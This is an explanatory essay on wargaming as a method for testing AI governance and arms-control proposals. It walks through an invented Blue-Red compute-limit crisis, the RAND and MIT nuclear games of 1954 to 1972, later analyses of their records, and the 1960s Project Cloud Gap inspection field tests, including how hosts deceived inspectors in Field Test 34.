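# Wargames as a test of AI governance and arms-control ideas: the nuclear and cyber precedents

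## What a wargame is and what it can test

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions in an invented conflict or crisis and then face consequences set by fixed rules or umpires. The modern form comes from Prussia. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), an officer named von Reisswitz and his son wrote instructions for representing tactical manoeuvres in the 1820s, and in 1824 the chief of the Prussian general staff saw the game and introduced it to the army. Other armed forces copied it, and businesses and emergency services later adopted it. In the 1950s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, had teams play whole governments, making diplomatic as well as military moves. These exercises are called political-military games, and most games about arms control or AI are of this kind.

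Arms control means agreements by which states limit the weapons they develop, test, deploy or use. An agreement usually needs verification (checking whether the parties are complying) and often a crisis procedure, such as a hotline or a duty to give notice before a missile test. AI governance is a looser term that covers laws, companies' own commitments and possible treaties. The proposals closest to arms control would forbid certain military uses, require states to tell each other about accidents, or require notice from anyone who uses more than a set amount of compute (the processing power used to train or run an AI system).

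Researchers cannot look up how AI governance and arms-control ideas would hold up under strain. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, recommend games for rare events and for subjects where evidence is hard to observe, and a nuclear crisis is both. Much of what matters about AI also does not exist yet. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, argues for using games to study software that advises the people in charge of nuclear weapons, because the systems are classified and the worry is about future ones, which leaves researchers very little to observe directly. McHugh (1966), in *Fundamentals of War Gaming*, a textbook for students at the US Naval War College, listed among the merits of simulation that people could use it to study "organizations and structures not yet in being", which would include a treaty still under negotiation.

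### A crisis in three turns

In an invented example, two states, Blue and Red, have agreed that neither will train an AI system above a certain amount of compute without telling the other. Five people play each government, in separate rooms. Three more form the control team, which runs the scenario and decides what follows from the players' moves. The scenario describes the world on the opening day. The players receive it as a bundle of made-up press releases, a device from the early American games that Bloomfield (1959) describes in *Political Gaming*. Blue's satellites have photographed a large new building giving off a great deal of heat beside a Red power station. (Satellites and sensors that a state uses to check an agreement from outside are its national technical means.) The control team privately tells Red that the building holds a training run just under the limit, next to a military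 project that Red's generals want to keep secret. Before play begins, each team writes down its goals and how it expects the crisis to unfold. Bloomfield, who ran such games at MIT, thought this step important because it gives the organisers something to compare with the players' later conduct.

In the first turn, which takes an hour and represents a week, Blue asks to visit the site. On the same day, it holds up a shipment of chips to Red, planning to release it in exchange for the visit. Red's players learn about the held shipment before they learn about the request. They see it as a punishment imposed before they have had a chance to respond, and they refuse the visit.

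In the second turn Blue checks the agreement to see how long Red may take to answer a formal request, and finds no deadline. The control team has to make one up and settles on ten days. Meanwhile Red's energy minister suggests letting Blue's engineers read the electricity meters at the power station, outside the fence, and work out from the readings how much computing the building could have done. Nobody in the Blue room had considered this.

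Someone has to decide whether that would work, which gamers call adjudication. In rigid adjudication, the control team rolls dice and follows a rule fixed beforehand, such as a table that gives meter readings a 70 per cent chance of settling the matter. In free-form adjudication, an umpire who knows data centres uses her judgement. McHugh also describes a semirigid method, in which the director can overrule the dice because the result looks unrealistic, or just because another result would make a better game. In this third turn, the roll favours the meter readings. They satisfy Blue, the chips go through, and the control team stops play.

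Afterwards the two teams meet, and Blue learns what was in the building while Red learns what the chips were for. Bloomfield wrote that nearly everyone who had taken part in the early political games considered this session perhaps the most valuable part. The organisers then write an after-action report, which describes what happened and what they conclude from it. These reports call for a little caution. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming initiative at the Hoover Institution, points out that reports from the 1960s drew on stenographers' verbatim notes, while recent ones are mostly polished summaries written for a sponsor, so outsiders cannot see where the conclusions came from.

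Wargames vary in size and strictness. Crisis 2030, a 2025 game described on the MIT Wargaming Lab's *Flagship Games* page, took two days and involved 30 people in four teams, one of which played private companies. A tabletop exercise is a lighter format in which players discuss a scenario, usually for a few hours, and advise on or decide a response. Many have no red team (players acting as the adversary), and definitions differ on whether an exercise without one is a wargame. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* accepts scripted events in place of a live opponent, as long as the players make decisions, meet resistance and have to respond to consequences. The economist Thomas Schelling, in a 1964 exchange at RAND summarised by the blog A Horse of Peas (2007), wanted at least two separate centres of decision, neither privy to the other's planning. Rubel (2006), in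 *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, excludes any event whose only product is what the participants said, which gamers call a BOGSAT ("bunch of guys sitting around a table").

### Kinds of game, and what is not a game

The same crisis could be used in three kinds of game. A teaching game is run for the experience it gives the players. Organisers run an exploratory game, typically once, to learn about the problem themselves. In an experimental game, researchers play the crisis many times while varying a condition, a practice that has spread since about 2017. They might play the Blue and Red crisis forty times, write a ten-day deadline into the agreement in half of the runs, and count how often Red refuses the visit.

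Most games both teach and explore to some degree, as McHugh conceded, but a game's purpose matters when someone later cites its result. Brewer (1974), in *Gaming*, a RAND paper on forecasting, notes that people hold teaching games to a lower standard than games meant to yield scientific findings. In freely adjudicated games, most often teaching ones, the control team may also decide the outcome in advance and then, as Rubel describes, work backwards to the events that must have led to it. Citing such an outcome as a finding would be a mistake, because the control team chose it.

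A field test, unlike a wargame, tries out real inspection equipment and procedures at a real site. Engineers who wanted to know whether electricity readings reveal computing would take meters to a data centre. In the invented crisis, the 70 per cent figure came from a table that somebody wrote, so replaying the game would not make it more accurate.

A computer simulation has no human players. The program makes the choices by rules that its authors wrote, and it can repeat a campaign thousands of times. Rubel and the NATO handbook do not count this as a wargame, although Schneider's group at the Hoover Institution has made the distinction less clear by giving the same AI crisis game to people and to large language models.

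Game theory drops the story as well. Its best-known model, the prisoner's dilemma, fits an arms agreement. Suppose a state scores 4 if it cheats while the other complies, 3 if both comply, 2 if both cheat, and 1 if it complies while the other cheats. Whatever the other side does, a state scores one point more by cheating, so both cheat and get 2 when they could have had 3. The result is clear and useful, but the analyst has to fix the options and scores before starting, so the players can't propose a new option, such as reading the electricity meters to check compliance.

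Rubel borrows the wargaming scholar John Hanley's scheme for matching tools to kinds of uncertainty. Engineering suits problems whose elements are known, statistics suits those where only chance is uncertain, and game theory suits those where the unknown is which of several known options a rival will choose. Wargames are for what Hanley calls structural indeterminacy, where people do not know enough to write down the options, the process or the other side's beliefs. Agreements on AI currently look like this kind of problem. Because wargames are loosely structured, the knowledge they produce is too. Rubel calls it "indicative", meaning that it can point to possibilities and likely causal links, but readers have to add their own judgement.

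### Four uses

People commission these games hoping to find an option nobody had thought of, expose a gap in a procedure, see how people decide, or estimate how likely something is. The Blue and Red crisis has an example of each, and these kinds of result do not all deserve the same trust.

The meter readings were the new option. Schelling gave the classic argument for this use in a 1987 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020) quotes. However rigorous or imaginative a person is, he cannot list the things that would never occur to him, so he needs someone else to play the other side. He also cannot judge alone how his move will look to others, just as someone who hides a face in a picture, in Schelling's comparison, cannot tell how hard it is to find. Blue could not have worked out alone that its bargaining counter looked like a punishment.

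The argument establishes that one mind is not enough, but the second mind may not need to be playing a game, since a sharp critic might have thought of the meters too. In 1959 Bloomfield suggested testing this by giving the same problem to a game, to an ordinary planning group around a table and to "one mad genius in a closet", and comparing what they produce. An option that comes out of a game is only a proposal, and the meters would still need their field test.

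The most solid findings from wargames are gaps in procedure. Rubel describes a homeland security game in which officers of a state emergency agency learned that they had to request federal help formally rather than expect it to arrive. He rightly calls this knowledge "not in the least conditional", because the requirement existed outside the game and anyone could check it. In 1905 the British general J. M. Grierson ran a five-month game about a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had counted on 42 ships and seven days to carry the army across the Channel, but in the game only 22 ships were in operation by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. That shortage of ships did not depend on who played the Germans. In a handbook written to revive wargaming, the UK Ministry of Defence credits the game with reforms that put British troops in the right place in 1914, though it may be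 overstating the game's effect.

With an unsigned agreement, this works only as well as the draft the organisers supply. A game can also reveal a gap that nobody then closes. In a wargame before the battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese umpires revived a carrier that a dice roll had sunk. Rubel defends the umpires because the hit was wildly improbable. He criticises the planners because someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet during its raid on the island, and they let the question drop.

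A wargame's value for watching how people decide is harder to assess. Players really do misread messages, quarrel with colleagues and run out of time, but the stakes are not real. Rubel finds players more aggressive than they would be with lives at risk, partly because no subordinate is there to protest and partly because nothing follows the last move. As early as 1964, Averch and Lavin's *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* compared the escalation of violence in RAND's games with real crises. Rautenbach, however, argues that games have greater external validity than surveys, meaning that immersed players who face consequences behave more like their real counterparts than survey respondents do. That may well be so, but the comparison is only with surveys, and for a crisis over advanced AI there is little real behaviour to check either method against.

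### Why likelihood is the hardest

The invented crisis ended quietly, but that result does not justify concluding that such crises probably end quietly.

Chance can also distort a wargame's result. Rubel describes a class at the Naval War College in which a small Red force beat a larger Blue fleet. Red needed a one or a two on a ten-sided die to score a hit, and it rolled five hits in a row. The odds of that are about three in ten thousand. Such a run would barely affect the average over a thousand plays, but organisers play most games only once.

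Repetition cures that and leaves something worse. Let *d* stand for a full set of circumstances: who decides, what they know, how the crisis begins and what follows from each move. The probability that a government would like to have is then

P(war) = Σ P(war | *d*) × P(*d*),

summed over all the forms the crisis might take. A game gives evidence about P(war | *d*) for the one *d* that its designers chose, and only so far as the players act as real officials would. If 60 of 100 runs end in war, ordinary sampling error puts the rate for that design between roughly 50 and 70 per cent. A thousand more runs would narrow the range and still reveal nothing about P(*d*), the chance that the world will look like the scenario. That number has to come from somewhere else. Brewer accordingly put the naming of a single most likely outcome generally beyond the method, while allowing that games can help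 people see a range of feasible ones.

Combining the results of different games doesn't help much either. Rubel recalls a military organisation that gave more weight to a finding the more often it recurred. In effect, it was counting experts' comments, and sponsors tended to invite the same senior people to one game after another. In the 1964 exchange that A Horse of Peas summarises, the RAND analyst Robert Levine raised a related worry, that players come to think a plausible scenario is probable because they have lived through it and none of the others.

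A wargame's design can apparently reverse its result. Two designs at RAND in the 1950s led to opposite outcomes on the use of nuclear weapons, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021). The choice of players matters too. When Schneider's team took a game it had run with NATO officers to South America, the officers there were readier to strike early at the enemy's nuclear forces. She suspects this was because they had not spent fifty years hearing about nuclear stability. But she finds that undergraduates play much as senior practitioners do in games of broad strategy, and that expertise matters more in technical games.

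Finally, umpires bring their own sense of what could happen. In 1958 some MIT students played out a revolt by French settlers and soldiers in Algeria, and the umpires questioned whether it was plausible. Such a revolt took place soon afterwards. Bloomfield listed this among several "startling anticipations" from the early games, but he did not say how many anticipations failed, so we cannot work out a hit rate.

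## Nuclear games at RAND and MIT, 1954 to 1972

Rival divisions of RAND, one of mathematicians and one of social scientists, designed the two games that led to opposite results on nuclear weapons. Each division called its design the Cold War Game. The mathematicians thought they could reduce international politics to quantities and rules, while the social scientists thought this left out most of what mattered. The political scientist John Emery reconstructed both games from RAND's archives for *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*.

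### The mathematicians' game

Olaf Helmer, Alexander Mood and their colleagues in the mathematics division were working on their game by 1954. They hoped it would eventually test real strategies for the Cold War. Helmer argued that researchers could not bomb armies and factories to learn about war, so they had to use a model instead. If one player followed a fixed American strategy and the others reacted as real countries would, the outcome should show where the strategy led. Political experts could help build the model and supply its data, but Helmer did not want them using intuition once play began. He described the player as "something like an analogue computer", which takes in a situation and puts out a decision.

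Play lasted two weeks. Each player represented a centre of power rather than a single country, and together they managed nineteen countries with simple economies of five commodities. They could trade, negotiate alliances, stir up strikes, overthrow governments, acquire foreign bases and fight conventional or atomic wars. They marked their decisions with chips and pegs on boards that anyone could see.

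A table fixed the effects of a hydrogen bomb attack. If nobody had yet struck the attacker that year or the target the year before, the target lost 50 per cent of its capital, 30 per cent of its population and 30 per cent of its forces. Otherwise the losses were 30, 15 and 15 per cent. A third level in the table set the losses at 60, 40 and 30 per cent in all cases. A quarter of the target's effective population spent the following year on emergency service.

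The players used these weapons readily. In one early round the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, a "synthetic Middle East", then occupied both. The final round covered about two years of game time and stopped when atomic war broke out. The only political scientist among the players complained that the game allowed no real political action. Helmer answered that it was full of threats, bribes and intrigues, and that he had never aimed for detailed realism.

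### The social scientists' game

Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and others in the social science division built their own version in response. They played it four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two rounds took a few days each and were mainly for working out the rules. The third lasted four weeks, and a dozen RAND staff spent about half their time on it. For the fourth, three senior American diplomats joined RAND's specialists, and the 13 team members did little else for a month.

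Teams played the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. To make a move, a player wrote down the decision, its date and which other governments would know about it. The referees could also demand the player's reasons and expectations. They then considered whether that country's leaders could take that action, given its laws and weapons, and the player could argue back. If the move stood, the referees decided what the other teams learned, and could pass on all of it, leak part of it or spread misinformation. A separate group, the Committee on Nature, added events outside any government's control, such as famines, popular unrest and the deaths of important people. The referees could also return to an earlier move and play out a different sequence from there.

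The Soviet and European teams had to act as they thought their governments would. The American team could try any strategy it judged best, unconstrained by the administration's policy or domestic politics. Goldhamer intended the game to provoke discussion, and his 1954 proposal said he did not plan to use it to test strategies quickly and efficiently. He later grew more confident. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) lists testing a strategy before it is tried in practice among the method's benefits.

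Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds. At one point the Soviet team modernised its forces but avoided aggressive moves, which divided NATO. The European players refused to spend heavily until they were convinced that the planned weapons and tactics made sense, and they became more aware of how many people an atomic war in Europe would kill. The allied teams also worked out conditions under which the United States might share nuclear weapons with Europe, an analysis the organisers considered one of the game's most useful products.

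### Why only one of them went nuclear

Emery attributes the difference to realism. He argues that the social scientists' players felt the weight of their decisions, and that this feeling engaged their moral intuitions even though nobody used moral language. Losses expressed as percentages made it easy for the mathematicians' players to stay detached.

Emery's best evidence comes from W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist who wrote in 1958 that players had felt a "sense of crushing responsibility". Davison reported that people who had called for bold policies in print or in the classroom became as cautious as the governments they had criticised. This is better evidence than a comparison of the two games, because it concerns the same people inside and outside the game. But Davison also helped carry the method beyond RAND, so he was not a detached observer. The evidence for the mathematicians'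 game is weaker still. They recorded all of the play, but RAND no longer has a machine that can read the recordings, and Emery concedes that it is "not certain why" the players were so willing to use nuclear weapons. The players may have been bored, or testing what the rules allowed.

There are other explanations, starting with the players. One game had regional specialists and serving diplomats, and the other had a single political scientist.

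The rules differed even more. Below the third level of the mathematicians' table, a state that struck first destroyed twice as large a share of population and forces as one that struck after taking a hit, so a player who expected war had a reason to start it. A country that lost half its capital also stayed in the game. The social scientists' rules encouraged restraint. Two of the three teams had to imitate governments that were not using nuclear weapons in 1955, and the referees could refuse a move that was inconsistent with a country's history. Some of the restraint therefore came from the instructions. The American team's restraint is more informative because that team was allowed to depart from official policy.

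Four rounds are also too few to show that nuclear war was unlikely in such a game. If each round had an even chance of ending in nuclear war, four in a row would still end without one about one time in sixteen, and if the chance were one in four, they would do so nearly one time in three. Only two of the four rounds were full-length games.

Later RAND games suggest that realism alone does not produce restraint. Averch and Lavin simulated three crises set in Europe between 1966 and 1969, using detailed scenarios and knowledgeable analysts who played national leaders. Both sides escalated in all three. Blue, the American team, usually began with small steps. When Red matched each one, Blue concluded that more small steps were pointless and escalated sharply.

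Averch and Lavin attributed much of this to the design of the games. The teams could communicate only through formal notes or a simulated hot line, which the control team screened. Without ambassadors or private conversations to explain what a note meant, a team tended to read a note not backed by a military move as a sign of weakness. The control team also played all the allies while knowing both sides' secrets, so neither side could really win over a wavering country. Averch and Lavin thought the rules were only part of the explanation, since a real crisis in Europe, where both powers had committed their prestige, might also have escalated quickly.

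Emery may well be right about what the social scientists' players felt, but the comparison cannot establish that this feeling kept them from using nuclear weapons, because the players, rules, secrecy and scenario all differed between the two games. To separate these causes, someone would have had to have the diplomats play the mathematicians' pegboard game, or have the mathematicians' players spend a month playing foreign ministers.

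### The method moves to MIT

The social scientists remained marginal at RAND, but their game spread. Speier and his colleagues presented it at universities and military colleges, and it impressed one of the diplomats from the fourth round enough that the State Department looked into using it for training. Davison took leave from RAND to teach at MIT, where he directed a game that caught the attention of Lincoln Bloomfield, a former State Department official. Bloomfield adopted RAND's conclusion that quantifying political factors oversimplified the world and confused any judgement of the strategies.

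His first game for professionals, in September 1958, ran for three days at Endicott House, a country house outside Boston. Ten teams dealt with a coup against the communist government in Poland. He concluded, among other things, that even a crisis on the line between the two blocs need not end in fighting if the teams act as their governments probably would.

The second game, in September 1960, reduced the number of teams to two. *The Political Exercise* (Bloomfield, 1961) describes it in detail. Seven people played the United States and seven played the Soviet Union, and each team had a military adviser. In the scenario, rebels had risen against a pro-Western government in a developing country. The Soviet team had to behave realistically, while the American team could follow whatever strategy it thought best. The teams never met during play. In each of four move periods, they worked out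 a strategy and gave their moves to the control team, which combined them with its own inventions and sent back a new situation.

Bloomfield wanted to study the use of military force, but both teams kept avoiding it. So on the second night the umpires moved the game clock forward thirty days and told each side that its position had eroded badly. Unless the teams at least considered sending in their own troops, they would lose ground they could not accept losing. The game ended in hostilities. One umpire maintained that he had accelerated the crisis rather than invented it, because the teams might have reached it themselves with more time. He may be right, but a reader who knew only the ending would think the players had chosen to fight without being pushed.

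Bloomfield also made plans for another research organisation to replay the same game, preferably alongside the round-table comparison he had suggested in 1959.

### What the players thought of it

By the end of 1964, MIT had run nine such games with 148 senior participants. In *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, Barringer and Whaley (1965) surveyed the participants about what they had gained from the games. They interviewed 25 players and sent questionnaires to most of the rest, and 82 people took part in total. The respondents closely matched the whole group on seven background traits, such as occupation and team role, but the 66 who did not take part may still have liked the games less. The centre that ran the games also produced the survey, a risk that Bloomfield acknowledged in his preface.

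Eighty respondents rated political-military games against other techniques they knew, on a scale from 0 (valueless) to 6 (uniquely valuable).

| Proposed use | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Training diplomats and officers for policy positions | 4.3 |
| Teaching university students | 4.3 |
| Discovering unanticipated policy options | 4.2 |
| Discovering unanticipated outcomes when strategies collide | 4.1 |
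| Preparing university teachers of international relations | 4.0 |
| Generating hypotheses about crisis decisions | 4.0 |
| Improving the foreign policy planning process | 3.8 |
| Evaluating existing US policies in crises | 3.8 |
| Testing hypotheses about crisis decisions | 3.8 |
| Determining the likely effects of US policies in crises | 3.7 |
| Generating hypotheses about international relations | 3.6 |
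| Testing hypotheses about international relations | 3.4 |
| Determining how other countries would probably react | 3.4 |

The gaps are small, but their order fits Schelling's argument about unforeseen options, since players thought games were better at turning up surprises than at forecasting another country's reaction. Ratings also varied by employer. Academics rated games highest for teaching, State Department staff for policy planning, Defense Department staff for training, and staff of the other government agencies for research. Barringer and Whaley took this to mean that people find in a game what they bring to it. The idea is attractive, but the evidence for it is thin. The State Department group had only five people, and the Defense group rated games 4.23 for training and 4.21 for planning.

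The games made a strong impression on players. Of 77 respondents, 50 called their involvement extreme or intense, and 19 of the 25 interviewees had at least a fair memory of a game that some had played six years before. Fifty-seven of 82 said they had learned something, but Barringer and Whaley concluded from the answers that "sensitizing" described this better than "learning." Having to work through a problem in detail mostly made players more alert to things they already knew, so a game's usefulness or danger depended on the ideas they brought to it.

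One part of the survey tested whether playing a game makes people expect its events to happen again. Barringer and Whaley described situations from the first eight games, asked what would probably happen, and compared the answers of those who had played the relevant game with everyone else's. They found no significant difference over the fourteen questions and concluded that playing does not narrow a person's view of a later crisis, but the groups were too small to settle the question. Eight respondents had played a game about a revolt in Iran in which American and Soviet forces both intervened, and all eight thought such an intervention unlikely. (This was probably the 1960 game, in which case they knew how the umpires had brought about the fighting.) All eight who had played a game about a civil war in Angola expected the war to set off a chain reaction across Africa, as it had in the game,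 compared with 34 of the 62 others.

The survey also gives some reason to doubt that realistic games make people cautious. Of 77 respondents, 25 said they had been more willing to take risks than they would normally have expected, 9 said less willing, and the rest saw no difference. Davison had described players at RAND as less willing to take risks.

On method, respondents complained that nobody could reproduce a game. They wanted standard scenarios, a standard role for the control team and many replays of the same problem before they would trust a game to test a hypothesis. Of the 74 who listed unrealistic features, 38 named the way the control team steered events, including its handling of time. Six years later, Shubik and Brewer's RAND paper *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (1971) described the dilemma that had divided RAND in the 1950s. Critics called free-form games unscientific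 because nobody could replicate them, but players in rigid games normally could not explore options the designers had left out. Shubik and Brewer proposed a compromise in which one person plays against a computer under partly fixed rules.

### The trouble with scenarios set in the future

Fifteen of the same 74 respondents, or 20.3 per cent, objected to the assumptions and projections that the scenario imposed on them. Barringer and Whaley attribute this to the difficulty of grasping a world several years ahead in which a few critical things have changed and everything else has stayed the same. No scenario can spell out everything that follows from a large change, and players fill the gaps with what they know about the present, often without noticing. The problem was far from universal, since sixteen of 62 respondents named the opening situation among a game's realistic features. But the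 question was open-ended, so the fifteen who objected did so unprompted.

Barringer and Whaley advised putting the one thing under study into a familiar world and changing as little else as possible. Some gamers had suggested the opposite, making scenarios as strange as possible to shake experts out of their habits. The 1960 game had been roughly consistent with Barringer and Whaley's advice. Its scenario was set one year ahead and stipulated that relations between the powers were fundamentally the same and that new military technology had not shifted the balance.

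A game about an unfinished technology can follow this advice only so far, because its subject is the unfamiliar part. In the invented crisis between Blue and Red, the players know how much compute the agreement allows but not what a system trained just under the limit can do. If one Blue player pictures a somewhat better office assistant and another pictures a machine that designs weapons, they will disagree about how hard to press for an inspection visit, and an observer will probably record this as a disagreement about inspections. The designers can add a page on the system's abilities, but that gives the players more assumptions to absorb, any of which may be wrong. Players in 1960 also disagreed, but they knew roughly what a nuclear weapon does from Hiroshima and years of tests. Nobody has such shared knowledge about a system that does not exist, so the game's result depends heavily on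 what its players happen to believe about AI at the time.

### Twenty-six games reread

Decades later, researchers used these records as another way to get many cases. Pauly (2018) used them in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* to study why no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945. He collected the archival records of 26 American political-military games played from 1958 to 1972. Some of the games had nuclear-armed opponents and others did not, and the players included senior officials and officers. The set includes games from both MIT and the Pentagon, although Emery describes all 26 as MIT games. The Pentagon ran its own series and reviewed its methods in *Reflections on the JCS-ISA Cold War Games of 1962*.

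According to Emery's account of the study, players used nuclear weapons in two of the 26 games, when American troops faced serious defeat, and regretted it afterwards. If these had been 26 runs of a single game, two uses would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 1 to 25 per cent. But they were different games about different crises, so there is no single rate to estimate.

Pauly also searched the records for five kinds of reason that players gave for holding back, and Ludvik (2019) reports the counts in *Article Review 120*. Players cited fear of retaliation (deterrence) in 12 games, the view that nuclear weapons were not militarily needed (practicality) in nine, and worry about reputation in eight. They gave ethical reasons in three games and mentioned the danger of setting a precedent in one.

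These counts fit poorly with Emery's account, in which moral feeling held the players back. Emery answers that strategists of the period considered moral talk unprofessional, so they kept their scruples to themselves and gave other reasons. This is plausible, but it makes his claim very hard to test with transcripts, because the players could have been silent about ethics whether or not moral feeling held them back.

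Ludvik admires the study but questions how much can be learned from the records, starting with the crises the players faced. How surprising their restraint is depends on how close they came to needing the bomb, but even the online appendix to Pauly's article often describes a scenario in just a few words. It lists MIT's first game, for example, as the "Poland crisis". Ludvik points out that NATO did not fight when the Soviet Union crushed Hungary in 1956, so the players may have faced no nuclear decision at all. Bloomfield's remark that this game did not lead to hostilities suggests that Ludvik is right, so the game is probably weak evidence of restraint.

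MIT's deterrence games are stronger evidence because their designers deliberately made small tactical weapons look attractive and low-risk, and the American players still could not see how using them would deter another attack.

Ludvik also found about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable. For example, Pauly coded that last remark as ambiguous, but it could be a practical objection. In a 1972 game, players reported that nobody had seen a real role for nuclear weapons in the limited action they faced, and then raised the danger of escalation. Pauly coded this as deterrence, though the first half seems to be about practicality. The reasons also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which mattered. Deterrence was the only reason recorded in five games and practicality in one, while the other three reasons never appeared alone.

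The stakes in these games were not real, but some of the players were senior officials. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, took part in such games. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton remarked that the crisis showed how realistic the games Thomas Schelling had run for the government were. Pauly also found the senior players much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates in similar games of the 1960s. This suggests that student games and public surveys may be poor guides to how leaders would behave, though Schneider has found the two groups more alike in more recent games of broad strategy.

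Still, comments about how real a crisis felt don't show whether players decided as they would have in a real one. Averch and Lavin noted that people in a government may resist, delay or quietly undercut even a president's ruling, and this hardly happens in a game. The records also contain no decisions made by Soviets. Bloomfield had worried from the beginning that "culture-bound Americans" would not react as the foreigners they were playing would. The Soviet team in RAND's 1956 round consisted of an American diplomat and two RAND analysts, and when a team like that held back, it was acting on American beliefs about Moscow.

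## Trying out arms control before the treaties, from the 1960s on

The games at RAND and MIT were about crises. A government considering an arms agreement also needs to know whether its inspectors could catch the other side cheating, and an umpire's judgement is a poor guide to that. The United States created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, and its director, William Foster, made inspection one of its first research topics. He headed a study group with members from the Pentagon, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the country's nuclear weapons. The group concluded that theory was not enough and that somebody would have to send inspectors to real sites.

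### Project Cloud Gap

From 1962 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Department of Defense jointly ran field tests under the name Project Cloud Gap. The agency's history of its work during the Johnson presidency, *The United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, describes seven completed tests. In the first, over the winter of 1963–64, four-man teams tried to count the armoured vehicles at Fort Hood, an Army base in Texas. Later teams watched a large military movement from seven ground posts and from the air, inspected air bases, and searched parts of Arizona and Nevada for traces of underground nuclear tests. At four missile factories the organisers varied how much access inspectors had and how often they came, from a continuous presence to one visit a month, and tried to get things past them undetected.

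Although these were not wargames, the missile test and a later one on warheads had an opponent who cheated, as a game with a red team does. That made them much more informative than a demonstration in which everyone follows the rules.

### Field Test 34

The warhead test grew out of an American offer to move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000. Each country would get the uranium by destroying weapons under inspection. Seeing more of a bomb would make inspectors surer that it was real, but it would also teach them more about how to build one.

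The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes a plan that kept foreign inspectors away from the dismantling. They would tour the empty building, inspect the outside of a batch of weapons, and wait beyond the fence while workers took the weapons apart. Then they would come back to check that nothing remained inside, and measure the uranium and plutonium that came out.

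The agency tried this between June and October 1967. The test used four sites because no single American site did all the work. Workers at Pantex in Texas took the weapons apart and burned the explosives while inspectors watched the fire. The plutonium went to Rocky Flats in Colorado and the uranium to Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The casings and other parts went to Paducah in Kentucky, where workers smelted or buried some of them. Twenty-six inspectors followed the material from plant to plant, most of them in teams of two or four. All but one were serving military officers, and all had some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry.

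They dealt with four identical batches, each containing ten real weapons due for retirement and eight fakes. Every fake contained some uranium or plutonium. The designers built four types of fake. They meant a Geiger counter to expose a converted practice bomb, a gamma-ray spectrometer to expose an artillery shell, and an X-ray to expose a doctored hydrogen bomb. The designers expected the fourth type, a training warhead from the Hawk anti-aircraft missile, to fool everybody.

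Teams worked at one of four levels of access and had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for doubting it. Specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission accompanied them and listed all the classified information the inspectors could have learned at any of the plants. Afterwards, anonymous experts scored how valuable each level of access would be to a foreign state.

| What inspectors could do with a weapon | Correct calls | Fakes caught | Classified items exposed | Value to a foreign state (score) |
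|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the outside, weigh and measure it | 48% | 3% | 34 | 9 |
| Also look through open access doors and use Geiger counters | 68% | 40% | 41 | 18 |
| Also take photographs and measure neutrons and gamma rays | 75% | 53% | 60 | 27 |
| Also study X-ray plates | 80% | 62% | 112 | 97 |

At the lowest level, the inspectors classified 48 per cent of the objects correctly. They would have scored 56 per cent by accepting every object as a real weapon, because ten of the eighteen in a batch were real. They caught almost none of the fakes and rejected about one real weapon in seven. The agency attributed some of this to guesswork.

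Opening the access doors and handing out Geiger counters raised the score by twenty points and exposed seven more classified items. X-rays added five points and exposed fifty-two. (The counts include some items that came out more than once. Without the repeats, the lowest level exposed 33 and the highest 60.)

These percentages come from only eight teams, and the figures for fakes depend heavily on which fakes the designers built. The designers had expected inspectors to catch none at the lowest level and 25, 50 and 75 per cent at the next three. A state with a lot to gain could presumably build more warheads like the Hawk and fewer like the practice bomb. The pattern across the levels is probably more reliable than any single figure.

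Better inspectors would not have solved the problem. Five teams from the weapons laboratories later reviewed the same evidence on paper, and with X-rays they did about as well as the officers. They got everything right only when they had full access to the disassembly, which the experts scored at 445. Even then, some were only 99 per cent sure the weapons would explode with full force.

The agency's experts and the staff of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission also disagreed about how much a Geiger counter gives away. The experts ranked the location of radioactive material as the least valuable kind of information in the test, apparently because they thought other countries would already know it. The Commission's staff, in *Project Cloud Gap Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1967), described what an inspector could learn with a portable counter as extremely sensitive, particularly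 for some of the hydrogen bombs. So the second row of the table looks like a good trade to the experts and a serious leak to the Commission's staff. Counting secrets does not settle the disagreement, because someone still has to decide how valuable each one is.

### Deception in the laboratory

The inspectors did worst when they measured the uranium and plutonium, because they were using the host's laboratory. Technicians swapped chemicals in front of them and rigged the instruments. In one trick, an inspector put his own sample into a mass spectrometer, and the staff then used a remote control to heat a different sample that they had already hidden in the machine.

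Inspectors caught 7 of 187 deceptions, mostly by luck. In one case, a rigged instrument broke down and gave an implausible reading. In another, a technician who had not understood the plan mentioned in front of the inspectors that someone had changed a part overnight. Three professional scientists from the company that ran Oak Ridge then faced twelve deceptions and caught none.

The tricks at Oak Ridge made uranium look about 2 per cent better than it was, and specialists thought a determined host could reach 5 per cent undetected. On the 40,000 kilograms that the Soviet Union would have handed over, 5 per cent is a shortfall of roughly 2,000 kilograms. The agency concluded that inspectors need a laboratory entirely under their own control. Anyone who has to check limits on AI using measurements from the other side's computers will face the same problem.

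Weighing what went into a plant and what came out was little help, although in principle the two weights should have matched. The largest gap a team recorded was 800 pounds, which was only about 3 per cent of a batch but almost as much as all the uranium and plutonium in that batch. Some of the scales were unreliable, some metal went up the chimney during smelting, and inspectors made mistakes converting kilograms to pounds.

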